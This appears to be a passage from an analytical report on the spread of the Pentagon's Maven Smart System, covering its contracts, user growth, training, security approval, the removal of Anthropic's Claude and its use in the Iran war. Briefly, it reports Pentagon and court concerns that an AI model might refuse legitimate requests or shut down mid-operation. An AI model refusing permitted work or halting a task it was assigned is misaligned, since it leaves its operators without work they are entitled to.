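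The largest figure came on 31 July 2025, when the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. It covers Palantir's commercial software in general, not just MSS, and replaces 75 existing contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 of these and a subcontractor on the other 60, so the Army had often paid another company's fee on top of Palantir's price. The Army describes the $10 billion as a maximum and "not any specific obligations or commitments" (U.S. Army, 2025).

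Danielle Moyer, who runs the Army contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that the agreement requires the Army to buy a minimum amount, which she did not disclose. After that, the Army can stop buying if a competitor offers something better. She added that each product has its own price, that larger orders earn discounts, and that other parts of the Pentagon can use the agreement.

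Moyer's legal freedom to leave may be weaker in practice. A headquarters that has moved its maps, target lists and reports into MSS would have to move them out and retrain its staff before it could use a competitor's product. Volume discounts also encourage the Army to put more of its work on one supplier's software.

### How much of the money the Pentagon has committed

The two MSS contracts have combined ceilings of about $1.37 billion. Federal spending records show much less in obligations, the amounts the government has legally committed itself to pay. Voidly, a website that republishes these records, lists $292.7 million on the first order under the larger contract, as of September 2025, and $70.7 million on an order under the smaller one. The total of $363 million is 26% of the combined ceilings. Any orders placed after September 2025 would raise that figure.

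Within a year of the award, the Army had committed 71% of the $99.8 million licence contract. It had committed 23% of the larger contract's new ceiling, equal to 61% of the original $480 million ceiling.

The first order under the larger contract ran until the end of May 2026, about two years after the award, so it cost roughly $146 million a year. At that rate the original ceiling would have lasted about three years and three months, so the Pentagon needed a higher one just to keep ordering at the same pace for the planned five years. The new ceiling leaves about $982 million for the last three years, or $327 million a year, a little more than twice the early rate. This looks more like a plan for steady expansion than the sudden leap that "billion-dollar contract" suggests.

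Orders for MSS under the Army's enterprise agreement can be much smaller. HigherGov lists one from January 2026 for up to $3.2 million over a year. The Army had committed $1.1 million of that by early May.

None of these sums gives a reliable price per user. The title of the $292.7 million order refers to a prototype of the user interface, so the order may include development as well as licences. Some later licences also cover everyone in a named organisation, so the number of users can grow quickly without increasing the licence fee.

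### How fast the number of users grew

In May 2025 Whitworth, the director of NGA, confirmed that Maven had more than 20,000 active users and said the number had more than doubled since January. In September 2026 Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy research chief, said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 that January to over 100,000, Harper reported. Mazol linked that increase to the war with Iran.

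A doubling time is the time a number would take to double if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. It equals the time between two counts, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one. The number of users grew by a factor of 2.5 in the 7.8 months from late May 2025 to mid-January 2026, so the doubling time is 7.8 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or 5.9 months. The table applies the same method to each period, treating "January" as the middle of the month and "more than 20,000" as 20,000.

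| Period | Users at start and end | Months between counts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Under 10,000 to 20,000 | 4.2 | Under 4.2 months |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | 20,000 to 50,000 | 7.8 | 5.9 months |
| January to September 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 8.2 | 8.2 months |
| May 2025 to September 2026 | 20,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 6.9 months |

According to CSIS, Palantir claims that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. That rate fits the period up to January 2026 well. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would mean 5,000 a year earlier, which agrees with the "thousands of users" planned in the May 2024 contract.

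The claim fits 2026 less well. At Palantir's rate, 50,000 users in January would have grown to about 129,000 by 22 September. Mazol said "over 100,000", which could include 129,000, but an official promoting the system would probably have used the larger number. Percentage growth therefore seems to have slowed during the year of the Iran war, when demand was presumably highest. The number of people joining each month still rose, from about 3,800 before January to about 6,100 after.

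A more serious problem with the early part of the curve is that Whitworth's 20,000 may include people who saw Maven's boxes in another program and never opened MSS. He was counting Maven users "across more than 35" software tools belonging to the services and combatant commands, while Mazol was speaking about MSS. If only 15,000 of Whitworth's users were on MSS, the number of MSS users doubled about every four and a half months up to January 2026, and growth has slowed more sharply since then than the table shows.

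The 100,000 MSS users are between 3% and 4% of the Pentagon's roughly three million people, who include 1.3 million active-duty troops as well as reservists and civilian employees. Not all of the users are on active duty, so fewer than 8% of active-duty troops use the system. If the number of users kept doubling every 8.2 months, it would reach half the department in about May 2029. Growth will probably slow well before then, because many of the department's people repair vehicles, treat patients or guard gates and have little reason to use a command-and-control platform.

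### The Marine Corps: two years from request to general access

The Marine Corps took less than a year to go from requesting an AI-enabled command platform to licensing MSS for everyone in the service. I Marine Expeditionary Force, the large combat force based in California, filed the urgent request in late 2024. The general responsible for developing the service's equipment approved it in March 2025, and the Marine Corps bought an MSS licence in August. These dates come from the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), the message that told units how to get the software.

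The U.S. Marine Corps press release *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced on 10 September that the contract gave "all Marines" access. But the message, signed the next day, limited access to a long list of commands and to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. It deferred access for the reserves.

Many junior Marines have little or no access to SIPRNet, which runs on separate computers in secured rooms. Those who did have a secret account still had several steps ahead of them:

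1. They registered their digital credentials with a login service run by NGA.
2. They used that login to request an MSS account.
3. Someone reviewed the request by hand.
4. If they heard nothing for two working days, or got a refusal, they contacted a support representative assigned to their unit or the project office.

Because Maven was split between agencies, Marines had to register with NGA to use MSS, even though their own service had bought the licence with help from CDAO. The people introducing the platform also confused it with NGA Maven, since the message describes MSS as a joint program of record, a status only NGA Maven had.

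Before this, the Marine Corps had tested MSS with a limited number of users at each of its three expeditionary forces. Afterwards it had to make the platform work outside large headquarters. During an exercise called Ivy Sting, its project team worked on ways for smaller units to use MSS data over weak or jammed connections, the U.S. Marine Corps reports. On such a connection, a unit may be unable to load the map even if it has all the accounts it needs.

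The Marine Corps then made part of the platform compulsory. From 7 July 2026, all units had to use a new application inside MSS to file operational situation reports, which are regular summaries of what a unit is doing, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026). The application replaced a manual process, so it may well save time, but a Marine does not need to use a detection algorithm or choose a target to fill in a report.

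In August 2026 the Marine Corps said that about 5,500 Marines had used MSS in the previous month. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) repeats the figure. It is the clearest public measure of MSS use because it counts people over a fixed period. That is roughly 3% of the 170,000 or so Marines on active duty, a year after the service bought a licence for "all Marines". Some of the 5,500 probably used MSS only to file the new reports.

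The equivalent share for the whole Pentagon, 100,000 users against 1.3 million active-duty troops, is more than twice as high. Marines may use MSS less than other troops, and the 5,500 may exclude Marines who get their accounts through a combatant command. The gap could also arise if Mazol's 100,000 were account holders rather than recent users. Monthly figures from the other services would settle this, but none appear to be public.

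Marines did not get general access until 1 October 2026, when a new licence added the reserves and allowed MSS on any network a Marine was already authorised to use. An anonymous source told Vincent that this meant unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. The unclassified version probably matters most for user numbers, because Marines can open it on an ordinary office computer. The Marine Corps did not say what the licence cost. It told each command to appoint someone to lead the work and said an updated implementation plan would follow.

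The process took about two years. The first licence came less than a year after the urgent request, but extending access to the whole service took another thirteen and a half months. Even then, Marines had only the right to an account. It took this long even though other commands were already using the product in combat and the service's leaders wanted it. The delay came from the networks, the account rules and the order in which the service chose to include its units, rather than from the software.

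### NATO bought faster than it could put the software to use

NATO had a similar experience. NCIA expected Allied Command Operations to begin using MSS within 30 days of the April 2025 announcement, and staff used it in an exercise that May. But the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reported that in August Colonel Arnel David, who leads the NATO headquarters team responsible for Maven, still described a later exercise, Steadfast Duel, as the command's first real test of the software.

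In 2026 the system reached initial operating capability, meaning NATO considered it ready for a first level of real use, according to Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*. NATO therefore took six months to buy MSS and at least nine more to reach that point. By November 2026 the software was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, and David was doubling the number of engineers working on it.

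Janes reported more uncertainty about the early period than the official announcements did. NATO had already installed MSS at two headquarters when Vice Admiral Morley said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley also said staff needed to be careful about how they entered and extracted data.

David's team is now connecting NATO's version of MSS to those of the US and other member countries, including Britain, Poland and Sweden. If that works, each new user will make MSS more valuable to the others, because allies will be able to share a map without building a special link. The shared system will also make it harder for any of them to choose a different product.

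### Who teaches the users

By 2025 Palantir and the military had to teach tens of thousands of people in units that had not asked to be test sites.

The Marines started with a smaller version of the help that Palantir's engineers had given the 18th Airborne Corps. Each Marine expeditionary force had support representatives who helped with accounts and training. Units could also send people to NGA's headquarters in Virginia or ask for a travelling team from NGA or Palantir. The Marine Corps expected so many requests that it put one office in charge of deciding which units went first. Anyone else could watch short videos on the secret network, though some of these were inside MSS itself and required an account.

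This help is not very expensive. The Army's Fifth Corps paid $188,093 for support from Palantir at Fort Knox from March to September 2026, according to Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox*. That is about $27,000 a month, which probably pays for one person or at most two. The same support for a hundred headquarters would cost around $33 million a year, which the Army could afford. It would likely be harder to find a hundred or more people who understand both the software and how a military staff works.

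The Army began moving the teaching into its own schools in early 2026. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, describes the plan at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, where the Army trains much of its leadership. It started with a week of lessons for instructors from 23 to 27 February. The instructors were then to produce:

- a standard eight-hour practical course for soldiers who operate MSS;
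- lessons in the core curriculum of the Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers to run the staffs of large units;
- material for the schools that train senior planners and future commanders;
- a course for people who want to build their own tools in MSS with little or no programming.

Mike Clowser, who led the operator training plan, said the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible because the software was being fielded so fast. The Army fielded the software before it had a standard course, which it was still designing nearly two years after signing the contract for wider use.

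Training at the staff college will take even longer to have an effect, because the main course lasts about ten months. If the class that started in summer 2026 was the first to study MSS throughout, its graduates will reach their units in mid-2027, three years after that contract.

On 20 February 2026, Captain Zach Marise of the National Guard's operations staff taught MSS to colleagues in Arlington, Virginia, using it to combine information such as weather and troop locations. Most Guard members serve part-time, which makes training harder to plan because someone who learns the software in February may not need it until an exercise in the summer.

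NATO was already training general users and developers separately in August 2025, when more than 100 people attended its training in Norway. In November, its headquarters in Belgium held a four-day event where participants trained for one day and then spent three days building tools, according to NCIA (2025). This shows that motivated people can start building after a day of training. But NATO had chosen the five teams from 31 proposals, so they were probably much keener and more skilled than the average staff officer.

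### Whether training has kept up

Nobody appears to have published how many people have completed MSS training. If each of the 50,000 people who joined between January and September 2026 had taken an eight-hour course in a class of 20, the military would have needed 2,500 classes in about 36 weeks, or roughly 70 a week. The Army did not have its standard course ready for at least the first two months of that period. Many of the new users must therefore have learned from videos, from a colleague or by trying things out.

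Eight hours of training may be enough for someone who files a report or looks up a unit's position, but it is poor preparation for checking an algorithm's detections. The 18th Airborne Corps's soldiers needed repeated exercises to learn when to distrust the software. A new user probably can't develop that judgement in eight hours, and will see the same yellow boxes without knowing how often they are wrong.

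Units also have to learn to use MSS together. The Marine Corps told its commands to expect several rounds of adjustment as they trained individuals and then whole staffs, connected their own data and rewrote their procedures. Stanley said in September 2026 that the organisations getting the most from AI had changed how they operated instead of automating what they already did. These changes take longer than creating accounts, and the user count does not measure them.

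No public evidence shows how quickly people forget what they learn. Loss of skills is likely to be a significant problem, because troops usually change jobs every two or three years and the software changes more often than that. A unit that trained its whole staff in 2024 could have few of those people left by the end of 2026.

Complaints from ordinary units are just as hard to find, but users may still be dissatisfied. The Marine Corps directs its units to record their experience with MSS on an internal lessons-learned site and to read the Army's equivalent. Outsiders cannot access either site. Manson interviewed early users, but nobody has yet done the same with the tens of thousands who joined after 2024.

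## Security approval and the arrival of language models

MSS users need a licence, an account and some training, and the software itself needs an authority to operate, which is a designated official's decision to accept the security risk of running it on a military network. Language models need the same approval. The Pentagon added one, Anthropic's Claude, to MSS in the two years after 2024 and then had to replace it, which gives a second measure of how fast it can adopt AI.

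### How a system gets authority to operate

The Pentagon's process follows the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, wrote for federal systems. The department's Instruction 8510.01 applies it to the military. In outline:

1. The office that owns the system defines what the approval will cover, including servers, software, connections and data.
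2. The office rates the harm that would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made the system unavailable.
3. It uses these ratings to choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, which has more than 1,000 entries. Some are technical, such as encrypting stored data. Others are procedures, such as regularly checking who has an account.
4. Engineers put the controls in place and document them.
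5. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses, and the owner writes a plan for fixing them.
6. An authorizing official, who must work for the government, reads the results and decides whether the mission justifies the remaining risk. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.
7. The owner keeps monitoring the system. Approval usually lasts at most three years, and a significant change can require a new decision sooner.

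An official may grant software an authority to operate despite known weaknesses if doing without the software would be worse, so the approval does not certify that the software is secure. Because the decision concerns security rather than accuracy, a detector that mistakes rocks for buildings can still receive full approval.

Unclassified, secret and top-secret networks need separate security approvals because each has its own servers, connections and threats. A supplier with approval for an unclassified version must repeat the process for the secret one, often on equipment that most of its engineers are not cleared to work on.

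Pentagon policy encourages authorizing officials to accept security tests that another office has already done, a practice called reciprocity. But each official remains responsible for their own network and can ask for more evidence, so a product that one command uses every day may still have to wait for approval at another.

NIST's framework sets no standard time for security approval. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor process that relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring, but an official still has to accept the risk.

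### Maven's approvals, from drone computers to the cloud

In 2017 Maven had no platform of its own to submit for approval. The team loaded its algorithms onto older systems that belonged to other offices, such as the computers that received ScanEagle video. Under the framework, the owner of an approved system has to judge whether new software changes the system's risk. That judgment had to be made again for each kind of system Maven joined, and Maven had no cloud service that could update them all at once.

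Retraining made security approval harder. The team revised its first algorithm six times in about a week, much too fast for a full security review of each version. It is unclear whether officials approved the retraining process as a whole or treated each version as a minor change because only the network's adjustable values were different.

New suppliers could start on the Secure Unclassified Network (SUNet) that ECS had built. It consisted of virtual enclaves, separate workspaces with their own rules about who could enter and what they could see. ECS could share a dataset or software across several enclaves or restrict it to one. A startup could therefore build and demonstrate a detector on unclassified images before it had access to anything secret.

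Probasco found that the enclaves let new companies start work sooner and made it easier for firms unfamiliar with the Pentagon to decide to join, but did not say how many weeks they saved. SUNet also postponed some of the wait rather than removing it, because a detector that worked there still needed approval before soldiers could run it on a classified network.

MSS simplified part of security approval because its users share a cloud platform, so officials can review one system for each classification level instead of many host computers. MSS can also hide data from users who lack the right role or clearance. Probasco credits this feature with helping NATO members take part in a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

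NGA was the authorizing official for MSS until 2026, although CDAO paid for the licences. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's research and engineering office to take over the role for both the platform and its commercial cloud infrastructure, DefenseScoop reported. That office also oversees CDAO. The same part of the Pentagon would therefore run MSS and accept its security risk, which should mean fewer disputes between agencies but also less independent scrutiny. The arrangement is not unusual, since NIST expects an authorizing official to have some responsibility for the mission.

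One former senior defense official doubted that security had kept up with the changes, telling DefenseScoop there were "probably a lot of flaws in there on the security side". The official did not identify any, so the claim still needs to be checked.

How long Maven waited for approval is much harder to establish than the dates of its contracts. Probasco, CSIS and DefenseScoop do not say when any version of MSS entered the process or when it received its authority to operate. Security approvals may account for some of the gap between the Marine Corps's two MSS licences, but the price of the larger one may also have contributed.

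### How Claude reached MSS

In 2023, Palantir publicly demonstrated a language model for military planning. In the demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield in ordinary language, received several possible courses of action and moved the chosen plan forward on the same screen. CSIS notes that the demonstration showed planned features, not a product troops were using.

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the software that connects MSS to language models. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks. Claude was the only model available in MSS, while Palantir's commercial customers could choose from a catalogue of models.

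About 16 months later, the US military was using Claude in its campaign in Iran. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Claude was running inside MSS, which was helping to find and prioritise targets there. Stanley confirmed on 17 March 2026 that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, but not what they used them for. CSIS also cites reports that the military used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of the former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro early in 2026.

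Computer vision took much longer, with five years between Maven's founding and the 18th Airborne Corps's regular use of Maven in support of Ukraine. In 2017 the team had to label the data, train the detectors and, later, find a company to build the map. Claude arrived as a finished product, and MSS already had users, data and a place on classified networks. The 16 months are therefore a better guide to how fast the Pentagon can add a new kind of AI to an existing platform. They also run from an announcement, because the date when an MSS user first opened Claude is not public.

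### What language models add

Language models can work with reports, orders and the list of detections that computer vision produces. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and develop possible responses.

CSIS describes several of the tools, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and software, and Maven Logic lets people build such functions without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the disclosure rules and help staff decide what intelligence they may share with an ally. This could save a lot of time because officers otherwise have to work through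 those rules by hand.

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The NGA supplies part of the system. CSIS repeats the figure without giving a baseline or describing any test.

A fivefold gain is possible only if the language model can speed up most of the remaining work. If a team using computer vision alone needs 100 minutes to handle a target, cutting the total to 20 minutes requires the model to take over tasks that took at least 80 minutes, even if it does them instantly. This is plausible if staff spend most of their time reading reports and drafting plans, but not if they spend it waiting for a commander's decision or for an aircraft to arrive.

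Users can also have a good model and gain little from it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing the home version with GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon site that offers language models for general work, and complained of being unable to build agents there, connect the models to other programs or use them inside an email account. Others may have had more access, since the Pentagon was teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026. MSS has its own tools for building agents and connecting them to other software, so its users may get more out of the same model, but nobody has published a comparison.

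### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted such limits when it signed a contract with the company, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making the same demand of four leading AI companies.

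The Pentagon held that the law should determine what the military does with its software, and that a supplier should not add restrictions. It also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation. Anthropic wanted assurances on both prohibited uses. The main argument for a limit on surveillance, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), is that existing law does not account for AI. The Pentagon can already collect a great deal of information about Americans, such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits, and a language model might be able to read all of it, which few people could.

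The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether "lawful" is a strict enough limit when the law was written for older technology, and partly about who should decide. A promise to obey the law would not have satisfied Anthropic on surveillance, because it was concerned about things the law might permit. The Pentagon's worry about reliability is separate and easier to test, because engineers could measure how often a model refuses legitimate military requests. Neither side appears to have published such results.

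Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

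Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, by 2 September. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called the designation unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Palantir therefore had to remove Claude from MSS while the military was using the platform in a war.

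### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

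On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk covered by the law. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Libloather, 2026) reposts a Reuters report that quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that models could shut down and cause operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

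On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

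Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to keep Claude in MSS. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring the model back unless the department chose to use it.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Palantir says that customers can switch models in its software, but the Pentagon found switching harder. In a 2026 statement that CSIS quotes, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not simply turn on other models, because getting one to run on a classified system took a lot of work. Both can be right, since changing the model inside AIP may be quick once another model is available on the same network, but in February 2026 none was.

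Officials and reporters have described the replacement at several points:

- On 17 March, 18 days after Trump's order, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- On 8 June, after 101 days, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.
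- On 10 September, after 195 days, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said that everything in MSS had moved "months ago".
- On 5 October, after 220 days, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried.

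If "months ago" means at least two months, the replacement in MSS was complete by about 10 July. Stanley's statement implies that the work did not begin before mid-April. The replacement therefore finished between 7 and 19 weeks after the order, probably towards the end of that range if the June tests included MSS.

One account, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026), contradicts Michael. Prior wrote on 30 August that MSS still ran Claude at its core and that Lin's ruling would probably spare Palantir a slow and expensive rewrite. Prior was writing for investors and cited no source inside the program. Michael was responsible for the transition, so he was in a much better position to know, but he also had an interest in reporting success.

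The rest of the department took longer, missing the 180-day limit by up to a month, judging by the date of the BBC's report. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article about the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. MSS moved faster than the average system, probably because all its language tools used a single layer of Palantir's software.

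OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok now run in MSS, judging by Michael's account in September of what its users thought of them. He said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Google has also agreed to supply its models for classified networks, but it is unclear whether any of them run in MSS.

Michael's comparison may be unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing, so users may have compared a recent ChatGPT with a Claude many months old. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, also said replacing Claude had no operational impact. Palantir sells the platform, and neither Sankar nor Michael has released test results.

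The change probably caused some disruption, at least for people who had built their own tools. Sankar told investors in the summer that MSS had more than 25,000 "builders". An assistant adjusted for one model may still run on another but give different answers, so its builder has to test it again. The Pentagon has not said how much of this work the change required.

The next replacement should be quicker. Part of the time in 2026 went to reaching agreements with new companies and getting their models onto classified networks for the first time, and MSS now has at least two suppliers. But a presidential order and a deadline sped up the 2026 replacement, and a routine upgrade would not have the same priority. AI companies release new models every few months, so if each one took 19 weeks to reach MSS, its users would often be a version behind the public.

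### The shortage of secure computing

The military also needs approved computers to run approved models. Mazol called computing power "one of our biggest challenges" in September 2026, Harper reported, and said the military's problem differed from industry's because it needed secure computing. The department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. A model can also repeat parts of its training data, so the military has to protect the model as carefully as the data.

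Maven faced a version of this problem in 2017, when it had to build its own clusters of graphics processors. Language models need far more computing power than the early detectors did, both to train and to answer questions, and the number of potential users has doubled since January.

Separate networks make the shortage worse because they cannot easily share processors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks each need 100 processors on a normal day and 300 in a crisis. If only one network is in crisis at a time, a shared pool of 500 would be enough. Without sharing, the military would have to buy 900, and 600 of them would be idle on a normal day.

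The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal, under which the government would own data centres and contractors would run them. Mazol said the department also wanted computing power in its most important regions and in containers that could go to units near the fighting. Such units may lose their connection to a distant data centre when they need it.

Mazol was arguing for this money, so he had reason to stress the shortage. The shortage did not stop the Pentagon from adding two new models to MSS within months. The limit on training is probably more serious, because it restricts how far the military can adapt a commercial model to its own secret data.

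## 2026: The Iran war and the order to make Maven permanent

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in the largest test of MSS so far. In February 2024, MSS had helped find targets for 85 strikes in a day. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. Terrill cites officials who say the total passed 2,000 within 96 hours, and Harper quotes Stanley's later figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. On 9 March, Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a permanent program.

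### How much of the pace came from MSS

These statements don't make clear what MSS did. CSIS says it "helped" strike targets, which could mean only that it carried a request from one headquarters to another. The officials Terrill cites went further, saying they had used Maven to identify the targets. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 an algorithm found first, how many were on lists before the war, or how many went through MSS only for approval.

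If all three counts start on 28 February, US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day over the next three, and about 325 a day for the remaining 34. The first two counts are minimums, so the true rates may differ, but the drop after the first day is large. Preparation is a likelier explanation than a change in the software's speed. The US and Israel chose when to start, so planners could list fixed sites such as air bases, assign a weapon to each, and move aircraft and ships into position beforehand.

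The later rate is better evidence of the pace a staff using MSS can sustain, because the prepared target list gets used up and the enemy moves what it can. Even so, striking 325 targets a day takes a great many aircraft, crews and missiles, and MSS can only help assign them.

The platform probably helped most with coordination. In May, Stanley (2026, *Written Statement for the Record*) told a House subcommittee that the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Synchronising presumably means agreeing which unit will hit what, and when. Stanley also said targeting timelines had shrunk from days to seconds. The two claims cannot both describe the whole process. The figure of seconds may refer to a single step, such as passing a target from one screen to another, which the 18th Airborne Corps had cut to under a minute by 2024.

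Stanley also said that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with detections already marked, according to Defense One. The officials said the system also processed about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take people 25,000 eight-hour shifts.

CSIS calls the first day's total "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before MSS, but gives no earlier figure. That implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day, which seems low for a full air campaign. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 1,380 sorties a day, including support flights, so a limit of 100 would mean that only about one sortie in 14 struck a separate target. The limit is more plausible for targets found and struck at short notice, since the coalition flew only about 28 missions a day against such targets in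 2003.

The claim may also have come from the NGA official's estimate that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast. But a staff that works ten times as fast cannot strike ten times as many targets with the same aircraft.

Stanley's public demonstration in March encouraged the idea that AI was running the war. "It isn't," a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop.

### The strike on the school in Minab

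One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reporters citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

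Better detection algorithms would not necessarily catch outdated intelligence, because the fault is in the data. MSS shows what its sources contain, and an old record can look as precise on a map as one from that morning unless the screen also gives its age. A detector can find a building, but a school may look much like an office or a barracks from above. Staff have to catch such errors in other ways, such as consulting lists of protected sites and rechecking each target shortly before the strike.

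If someone did raise a warning and others ignored it, the failure was in how people made the decision. "Over-reliance on AI" is harder to interpret because it could mean that staff accepted a detection without looking at it properly, or that they trusted a target because it had already passed through an official system.

Palantir's statement is compatible with all three reported causes, since software can display an outdated record while working as designed. But the company has an obvious interest in which cause is blamed. So do officials, because blaming AI draws attention away from whoever failed to update the record or act on the warnings. Outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most while the Pentagon withholds its findings.

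### Whether adoption outran the upkeep of data and checks

MSS seems to have spread faster than the work needed to keep it reliable. In the month the war began, inspectors general reported that NGA had no formal process for sustaining Maven's AI capabilities. The Army's first week of lessons for MSS instructors ended on 27 February, the day before the first strikes. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, Probasco attributed the lack of formal training to MSS's status, saying that the armed services do not really start on training and maintenance until they see that something is a program of record.

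Outdated target data is a much older problem than AI, though. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because the military's databases did not have its current location.

MSS may still increase the number of such mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody notices. A staff using MSS to strike 13,000 targets would then make 13 bad strikes, while a staff that could handle only a tenth as many in the same time would make one or two. The faster staff would need records with a tenth of the error rate to do no more harm than the slower one.

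The pace alone does not prove that the checks were superficial. If each target needed two hours of human review, again an invented figure, 325 a day would take about 81 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 would take 250, and staff could have done much of that work before the war. The US military could find that many people, but it has not said how many it used or how long they spent on each target. Early review is also risky, because a building's use can change before the strike.

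### Feinberg's memo

Feinberg's four-page memo of 9 March gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September. Program-of-record status, he wrote, would bring stable funding, rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. The main tasks were to:

- move oversight of MSS to CDAO within 30 days, and transfer the administration and support that NGA had been providing;
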